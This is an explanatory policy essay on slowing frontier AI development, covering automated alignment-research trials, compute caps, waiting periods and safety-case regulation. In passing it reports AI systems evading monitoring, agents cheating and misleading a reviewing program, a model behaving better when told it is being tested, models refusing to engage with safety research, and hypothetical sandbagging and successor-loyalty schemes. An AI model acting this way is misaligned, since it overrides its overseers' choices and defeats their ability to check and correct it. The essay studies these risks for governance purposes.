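The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a similar concern. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. It warns that AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. The report covers likely future changes, while Pachocki describes a decline that OpenAI's internal tests already indicate.

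Pachocki considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that it is also better at avoiding monitoring. Astra may therefore be safer on average, but its remaining faults may be harder to find.

Weaker monitoring is a problem both for a careful lab, which can act only on faults it notices, and for any pause triggered by an alarm, as OpenAI's September halt was. If monitoring gets worse, labs could have fewer alarms and pauses without being any safer. A pause that starts on a fixed date or at a fixed level of training compute would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to judge when it was safe to resume.

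Pachocki does not conclude that labs should stop altogether. He thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He believes there is now only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems. He also observes that progress in alignment has usually been intertwined with progress in capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only after labs built models that reason in writing. If that pattern continues, a long halt to capability work would also hold back some safety research.

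But he doesn't think the need for defense excuses recklessness. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Meanwhile, OpenAI is directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he is not recommending a great acceleration for the research community as a whole.

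## Whether alignment research would catch up: the 2026 trials of AI researchers

The case for a pause assumes that researchers would use the time to make AI safer. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 were too short to test this assumption. Better evidence comes from two studies published in August 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program. One tested whether AI agents can do alignment research, and the other whether AI models can recognize which safety research is worth doing.

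### One or two years, or many

Amodei expects that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, because he sees current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and he calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous".

Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different goals. Cutting a 30% risk to 15% would greatly reduce it, but 15% is still not very small. Amodei could therefore be right about what the first two years would achieve even if Lifland is right about how much danger would remain. A pause can also be worth trying without making the risk very small, as long as R_P, the risk if the pause succeeds, is well below the risk of relying on the careful lab.

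Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what it takes to build AI safely. Mowshowitz sums up Amodei's view as operational excellence plus moderate caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it without an argument. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and thinks that knowledge is still far off. If Amodei is right, labs mostly need time to improve and apply methods like those they have, but if Lifland is right, researchers still have to make basic discoveries.

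### What the agents did

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of models that anyone can download. These models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
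| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
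| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared results and code, so they could build on one another's work. They were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

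A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, so raising a model from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40% overall, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. They also disqualified any method that significantly weakened the model at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

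For each of the ten failures, the agents found methods that reduced it, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced almost every failure in audits with Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The improvements varied a lot in size. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. In two runs on sycophancy, the same set-up closed only 23% and 29%.

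### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on the same benchmarks. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

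The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, which a researcher might have fixed with a second attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labor, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

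The agents also cost much less to run, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

In an earlier 2026 trial, agents worked on the harder problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and that of a model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agent work and about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, cheap agents could make each month of a pause much more productive.

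However, the August agents relied heavily on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on earlier work. For power seeking, 95% used another standard kind of training. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, the results were much better in audits for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference. All of this fits Amodei's view that labs need to refine the methods they have better than it fits Lifland's view.

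The monitors caught agents cheating 39 times in 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score might manipulate the tests or hide what it was doing.

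### Judging which research matters

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to choose between research projects, which the August agents did not have to do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments, mostly in answer to questions derived from real proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

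The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed with the experts 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as random guessing, although both were among the best models at long practical tasks. Because there were so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

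LessWrong readers pointed out a weakness in how *TASTE* compares models with people. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, but the models had not. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One author accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The labels therefore record experts' fairly quick opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

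This makes the result less damning for the models, but it doesn't help the case for a pause. If experienced researchers hardly agree on which projects are promising until they discuss them, human judgment may also be a weak guide to how to use the time a pause would provide.

Another test points to a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that people chose but did much worse at matching their specific approaches. The test measures resemblance to human research more than quality, since a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

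The August agents did much better because they could score every method they tried. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### How much a pause could gain

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that labs can give even untrusted AI systems tasks whose numerical results are easy to check. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That is close to what governments would need to know before ending a pause.

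The table shows roughly how the measurable share of the work affects the amount of research that could be done in a two-year pause. It gives the number of years the same research would take without AI help, if agents took over all the measurable tasks and did them ten times as fast as people, and people spent the time they saved on everything else. The numbers are invented, and the last column is an upper limit that assumes agents finish measurable tasks instantly.

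| Share of current research time spent on measurable tasks | Agents ten times as fast | Agents instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 6.2 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 10.5 years | 20 years |

If half of alignment work is hard to measure, agents that did the other half instantly would at most double the progress made in a given time. Amodei's hopes for one or two years look more realistic toward the bottom of the table, and Lifland's doubts look stronger toward the top. Nobody has measured what share of the work is hard to measure, and it probably depends on which discoveries alignment needs.

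In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith gives one reason for optimism about the harder part. Agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for checking AI systems and their research, such as tools for detecting scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Better tools would make it easier to trust AI with questions whose answers can't be simply scored.

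Some experiments are slow no matter how many agents are available. The August agents could test about 150 methods for each failure because training took only half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents, each running one trial at a time, would need 90 days to test 150 methods. More agents and chips could run more trials at once, but they couldn't shorten a trial or let researchers learn from one before it finished. A pause helps this kind of research by giving it more calendar time.

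The extra research could also produce a convincing wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from sabotage and from failure to find a solution. Researchers who know they have failed can extend the pause, but if AI-written research contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, researchers may end the pause in the false belief that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone, because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise.

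### Today's models or stronger ones

During a pause, labs could use today's models for safety research without first having to trust a more capable generation. Some evidence suggests this would be reasonably safe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with such research. These models are older than the ones that broke into outside companies in 2026, so the result is only modestly reassuring about today's models. When the work has a measurable result, though, a lab can rely more on separate scoring and close monitoring than on the model's good intentions.

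The disadvantage is that a pause also stops AI assistants from improving. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people at judging proposals, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. A lab that keeps going may get assistants with better judgment, but it probably can't rely on this, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

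The careful lab would use each new generation of models to help make the next one safe. In an early test of this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

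This is encouraging for the careful lab, because a weaker model that people have already studied may be easier to trust than its successor. But the two models were very close in capability, and the unfinished one had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues reported. They did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage in which OpenAI's agents became more inclined to cheat.

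Stronger models may also be harder to check. In a small, tentative test, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less with or without the line, so it may well be the better assistant. But its good behavior on tests may not carry over to real safety research.

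The loss of oversight that Pachocki described is only partial. OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra* reports that the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. For the careful-lab plan to work, checks such as monitoring this reasoning must last until stronger models have helped build better ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes going into recursive self-improvement without better alignment as "rolling very scary dice".

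### Keeping safety research from raising capability

Safety research can make AI more capable or more profitable, which would undo some of the benefit of a pause. Customers would pay to fix several of the ten failures, such as hallucinating or following instructions planted in the model's data, and labs could later spend the extra revenue on larger training runs. Labs have good commercial reasons to do this work even without a pause, so a pause would add most by supporting safety research that isn't profitable.

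A lab could also redirect the agents themselves. They need a score to improve, a training budget and a scoring program, but the score doesn't have to measure safety. A LessWrong reader similarly objected that Anthropic could use *TASTE* to train models with better research judgment in general. One of the paper's authors replied that training on one hard-to-measure skill does not seem to transfer well to others, since models would otherwise already be much stronger, but accepted that transfer might improve.

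A limit on the size of training runs would partly separate the two kinds of research. It would slow the search for training methods that help most at large scale, but still allow experiments like those in August, which needed one chip for half an hour. But small experiments could also produce useful capability ideas, which would add to the overhang.

As one of the August safeguards, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability. The rules of a pause could also exclude methods that significantly increased it. This test would detect improvements in the trained model, but not an insight that a researcher remembered and used later.

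Governments could instead limit how much computing power goes to capability research, or require a minimum share for safety, but then somebody has to decide which projects count as capability research and which count as safety. Work on reward hacking, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful. A lab would be tempted to label as much research as it could "safety", so embedded evaluators or government inspectors would need to see the experiments themselves, not only the lab's accounts of them.

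## A slowdown required by US law

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A few days later Willison (2026), a software blogger, reported 1,324 signatures. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of the startup Safe Superintelligence were among the signers.

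The signers want the means to slow AI development to be ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request sets no start date, target speed or test for when a slowdown is needed, so people who disagree about all three could sign it. OpenAI wrote, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to slow it. The company hoped to help the government and other labs prepare.

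A national law would let a careful lab slow down without falling behind its American rivals, though it could still fall behind foreign ones. A failed attempt to pass such a law would do little harm, because the lab would have kept working in the meantime.

### The White House accord

By the autumn, the heads of several labs had said they were open to slowing down. Altman told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, Axios reported. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

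The government's response was a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump prefers for AI) with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that it recommends for companies with frontier models:

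- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

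The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have acted on those warnings, but the accord sets no penalty for a company whose committee ignores such warnings.

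### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation because voluntary measures fail if even one company ignores them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
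2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic already has.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
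5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three principles would mostly help people notice danger, although the power to block a model could also stop a company's progress. The last two would slow development directly. To pace development, Amodei suggests blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

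To keep China from catching up, Amodei would combine these rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers, and better protection of American models and methods. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas.

Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. This is a reasonable worry about compulsory assessments and tests, because their fixed costs would burden a small company more than Anthropic. It is less convincing against a waiting period, which would delay the leading lab's use of its own best model.

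The chance of such a law is hard to judge. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, was more hopeful, because Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate.

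Technical preparation is a smaller obstacle. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the government could already make American companies slow down on short notice, though more preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. Some of the rules might need approval from Congress, while state law or an agreement among companies might be enough for others. The project's researchers wrote the proposals in about a week and called them tentative.

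### Using all computing to serve customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a full stop to capability research. Each company could use its compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. It could keep earning money but could not train new models.

Inspectors would check whether the work was really for outsiders. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access to the company's systems.

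A company could cheat by having a friendly customer use its models to produce training data, then taking the data back. It could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. A company could still get ahead by stockpiling training data in advance, or by having its staff use a little compute to look for ways to run models more efficiently. Both would add to the overhang.

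Under this stop, customers get all the compute, so a lab has none left for its own safety experiments. That is a serious drawback if the pause is meant to let safety research catch up. Outside researchers could still study the models as customers, but with less access than the lab's staff. The AI Futures Project would like to set aside some compute for safety, but inspectors would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which would make the rule harder to enforce. The project treats the full stop as temporary, until the government has a rule that allows some training to resume.

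### A research compute cap

A research compute cap lets capability research continue on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project first proposed setting the cap through two minimums. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

The project would make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share, to discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could then use. But the rule might also lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant to frontier models. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share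 later.

By November, members of the group preferred to cap capability research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose three steps for measuring it:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how long it took.
2. The company classifies the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip can do more work than an hour on an old one.
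3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each kind of work, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

In the illustration, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. With a cap, it uses 19% for capability research and 51% to serve customers. Research that does little to raise capability and monitoring of customers for misuse each grow from 4% to 11%.

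A company could cheat by mislabeling its experiments or rearranging its projects to fall outside the definition. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would resolve doubtful cases against the company, because they think it is better to count some harmless research toward the cap than to let useful capability research escape it. They don't worry about work that uses very little compute.

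A company could also hide chips from the auditors. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that hidden compute would undermine nearly every kind of slowdown. The auditors would need to know how many chips the company had, as well as how it used the ones it declared.

In the web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the three basic steps would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the legal amount. The cap would still slow the company considerably if it had been using 64% before the cap.

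### A waiting period

Under a waiting period, a company could finish training a model, test it and sell it, but would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Until then, its researchers could use only older models for capability research. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

The wait matters more as AI gets better at research. Today a model may be only modestly more useful than one from three months earlier. If recursive self-improvement speeds up, three months could separate models of very different ability, and a company limited to the older one would lose much more. People who doubt that progress will speed up that much would, by their own forecast, give up little by accepting a waiting period.

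The rule would give researchers time to study a model before it helped build its successor. This would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or pass its aims on to the next model. The public might also get to use new models before the lab's own researchers did, which would make it harder for the lab to advance far in secret.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as capability research. They would also need full records of a company's compute, because the company could run a forbidden model on hidden chips. The law would have to cover two other loopholes that Lifland describes. An outside firm could use the new model to do research and send the results back, or the company could use a rival's public model.

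Amodei's rule would count a model as new only if it had "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might also avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to start the wait. Applying the rule to every improvement would prevent this but give auditors more work.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean consider a compute cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. They would ideally use both but would support either one alone if it were much easier to pass.

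### How much time the rules would gain

The AI Futures Project uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how long different measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland gives the estimates for waiting periods and Anthropic's training delay, and Larsen and Dean give the estimate for the cap.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
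| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Same 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About 1 year |

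A waiting period can cause a delay longer than the wait itself, because it slows the work on each generation of models and the lost time adds up. The estimates for the 60–90 day wait assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. If it applied only to large improvements, as Amodei proposes, the delay would probably be shorter.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for such a close race. Lifland's estimate is far smaller, but it is of the delay to dangerous AI. Postponing one AI model by six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead. It would delay dangerous AI much less, because the company's researchers kept improving their methods and can use them in the postponed run. Amodei said that this smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's figure implies that it would make up about 94% of the six weeks, though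 he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The extra weeks could still make the next model safer. According to Slashdot, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They are fixing security flaws, building restricted computing clusters and cleaning up training data. The AI Futures Project's estimate includes only the delay, not any benefit from this work.

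The cap gains much more time because it slows the search for better methods as well as the training of new models. But a cap set as a percentage becomes looser as a company buys more chips. If the company's compute quadrupled in a year, as in Gan's scenario, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one. That is close to the 64% used for capability research before the cap in Larsen and Dean's illustration, so after about a year the company could be doing nearly as much of that research as before.

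Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate and don't think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover. They would use the time to prepare a more lasting policy, such as the international slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. A federal law is also very unlikely to take effect by January 2027, when the new Congress will have just begun work. The companies could start a cap sooner by agreeing to one voluntarily.

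The estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the researchers' judgments about how AI will develop. In August, the group's members had median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering, which they call Automated Coder. For their August proposal, they also assumed that the 25% of compute set aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on capability research. Nobody has slowed AI research by law, so there is no direct evidence to check the estimates against.

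The safety gained would also depend on where the compute went. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead considers moving compute from customers to safety research. This doesn't change when capabilities arrive. In Gan's model, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The gain is largest when companies do more of the safety research early.

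Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most another percentage point in Gan's tests, which limit how much service customers can lose. Gan's other work, on a common rule for several labs, suggests that a much longer slowdown could reduce the risk more. The result is useful because a law that moved compute from customers to safety research might face less opposition than one that delayed new models. However, Gan had to assume how much the extra safety research would achieve, and even a 51% chance of catastrophe is extremely high.

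### Approval by safety case

The AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would examine a company's safety case, models and plans, then estimate the risk of letting the company continue for a set period. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep its risk below a limit. A company that exceeded the limit would have to make its work safer or slow down until it was back under it.

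A law based on estimated risk would reward precautions that a compute cap does not. A company might switch to a training method that was ten times less efficient but much safer, to lower its estimated risk. If a model tried to make its successor loyal to itself, the company would have a reason to stop using that model instead of just doing less research with it. Companies could also go faster when they had good evidence that doing so was safe.

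The checks would depend on the assessors' competence and honesty. A company could train a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous ability, present its evidence selectively, or press the assessors for a favorable estimate. Reviewing the model's training and training it further on the tested tasks might expose the first trick. It would be much harder to prove that an assessor had yielded to pressure, because the estimate would be a matter of judgment.

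The AI Futures Project gives an example of how such a limit might work. Suppose that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed. They think a well-run domestic regime could lower it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, the project converts the 40% into an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

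The 1% follows if the risk is spread evenly over 18 months. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If r is the risk in each, and the risks are independent, the chance of no takeover is (1 − r)^54. For this to equal 60%, r must be about 0.94%. The same calculation for a total risk of 75% gives 2.5% per company per month, so the regime would have to cut the monthly risk by more than 60%.

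But a slowdown would probably make the dangerous period longer. If that period lasted 30 months, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would have a combined risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's monthly risk would have to average less than 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore has to depend on how long companies will work under it. The AI Futures Project expects less risk early in the period and more later, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average.

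All of these percentages are judgments, and the project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment will be. If its numbers were right, though, the law would be worth seeking even if it was unlikely to pass. A 25% chance of getting the regime would lower the expected risk from 75% to about 66%, assuming a failed attempt did no harm.

The limit would also be extremely loose by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. Still, the AI Futures Project thinks companies might find even 1% very hard to achieve.

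### The dispute over safety cases

In August the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal regime was a limit based on risk assessments. Its main objection to a constant compute cap was that most of the delay would come while AI was still fairly weak. It thought extra time would be worth more later, when the danger was greater and AI could help more with alignment. But it warned that risk assessments would take time to prepare and that companies would try to influence them.

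*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), published by the same group in November, puts much more weight on these problems. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unclear evidence and disputed judgments, under strong pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies could then claim that the models had been certified as safe. Like Sacks, Westover calls this danger "regulatory capture", but Westover wants a much stricter slowdown.

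Westover's other main objection would apply even if auditors could tell perfectly whether a model was safe to use. A foreign government or criminals might steal dangerous methods that a company had developed but not used. Waiting to slow down until a model is nearly too dangerous also leaves little time to negotiate with other countries, or to react if the assessment is slightly wrong. A company that slows down now gives other countries better evidence that it is serious than one that promises to stop later.

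The August and November arguments are compatible, because a good safety-case regime could be the best option once a science of risk assessment exists and still be a poor choice today. The companies' experience supports Westover's doubts about relying on one now. Anthropic struggled to tell whether its models had crossed its danger thresholds, and OpenAI treats full safety cases for frontier training as an aspiration.

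A strict regulator might respond by refusing to approve any dangerous model until somebody could write a convincing case. Westover considers excessive delay a smaller problem than lenient approval, but such a delay could give an adversary time to build powerful AI first.

Lifland supports giving the government power to block training and releases despite these difficulties, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks. Lifland and Amodei disagree about which measure to rely on most. Amodei would block models when safety has not kept up with capability, while Lifland would begin with a compute cap that applies regardless of the assessment results.

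A compute cap also requires judgment, because auditors must decide what counts as capability research. But the consequences of a mistake are usually smaller. If auditors misclassify some experiments, a company advances somewhat faster than intended, whereas wrongly accepting a safety case could put a dangerous model into use. Regulators would also find it harder to favor one company if the same percentage applied to all of them.

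Westover suggests several stricter rules for the near term. One is a six-month waiting period, and another would bar companies from doing AI research with any model made after January 2026. A third would cap the compute for that research at zero, or at 10% of what a company was using at the end of 2026. The 10% cap would be a fixed amount, so it would not rise as the company bought more chips.

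## How long the United States could slow down before China caught up

The usual objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that a less careful rival would take the lead. If a law slowed every American lab, that rival would most likely be Chinese. The strength of the objection depends on how long China would take to catch up and whether Chinese AI would be more dangerous than a careful American lab's.

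### Measuring the lead

Benchmark lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. A compute ratio compares the two countries' stocks of AI chips. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Catch-up time matters most for a pause, but nobody has observed it, because no leading country has stopped.

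How far Chinese models appear to lag depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were not public. DeepSeek's model scored 96% on a math contest, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

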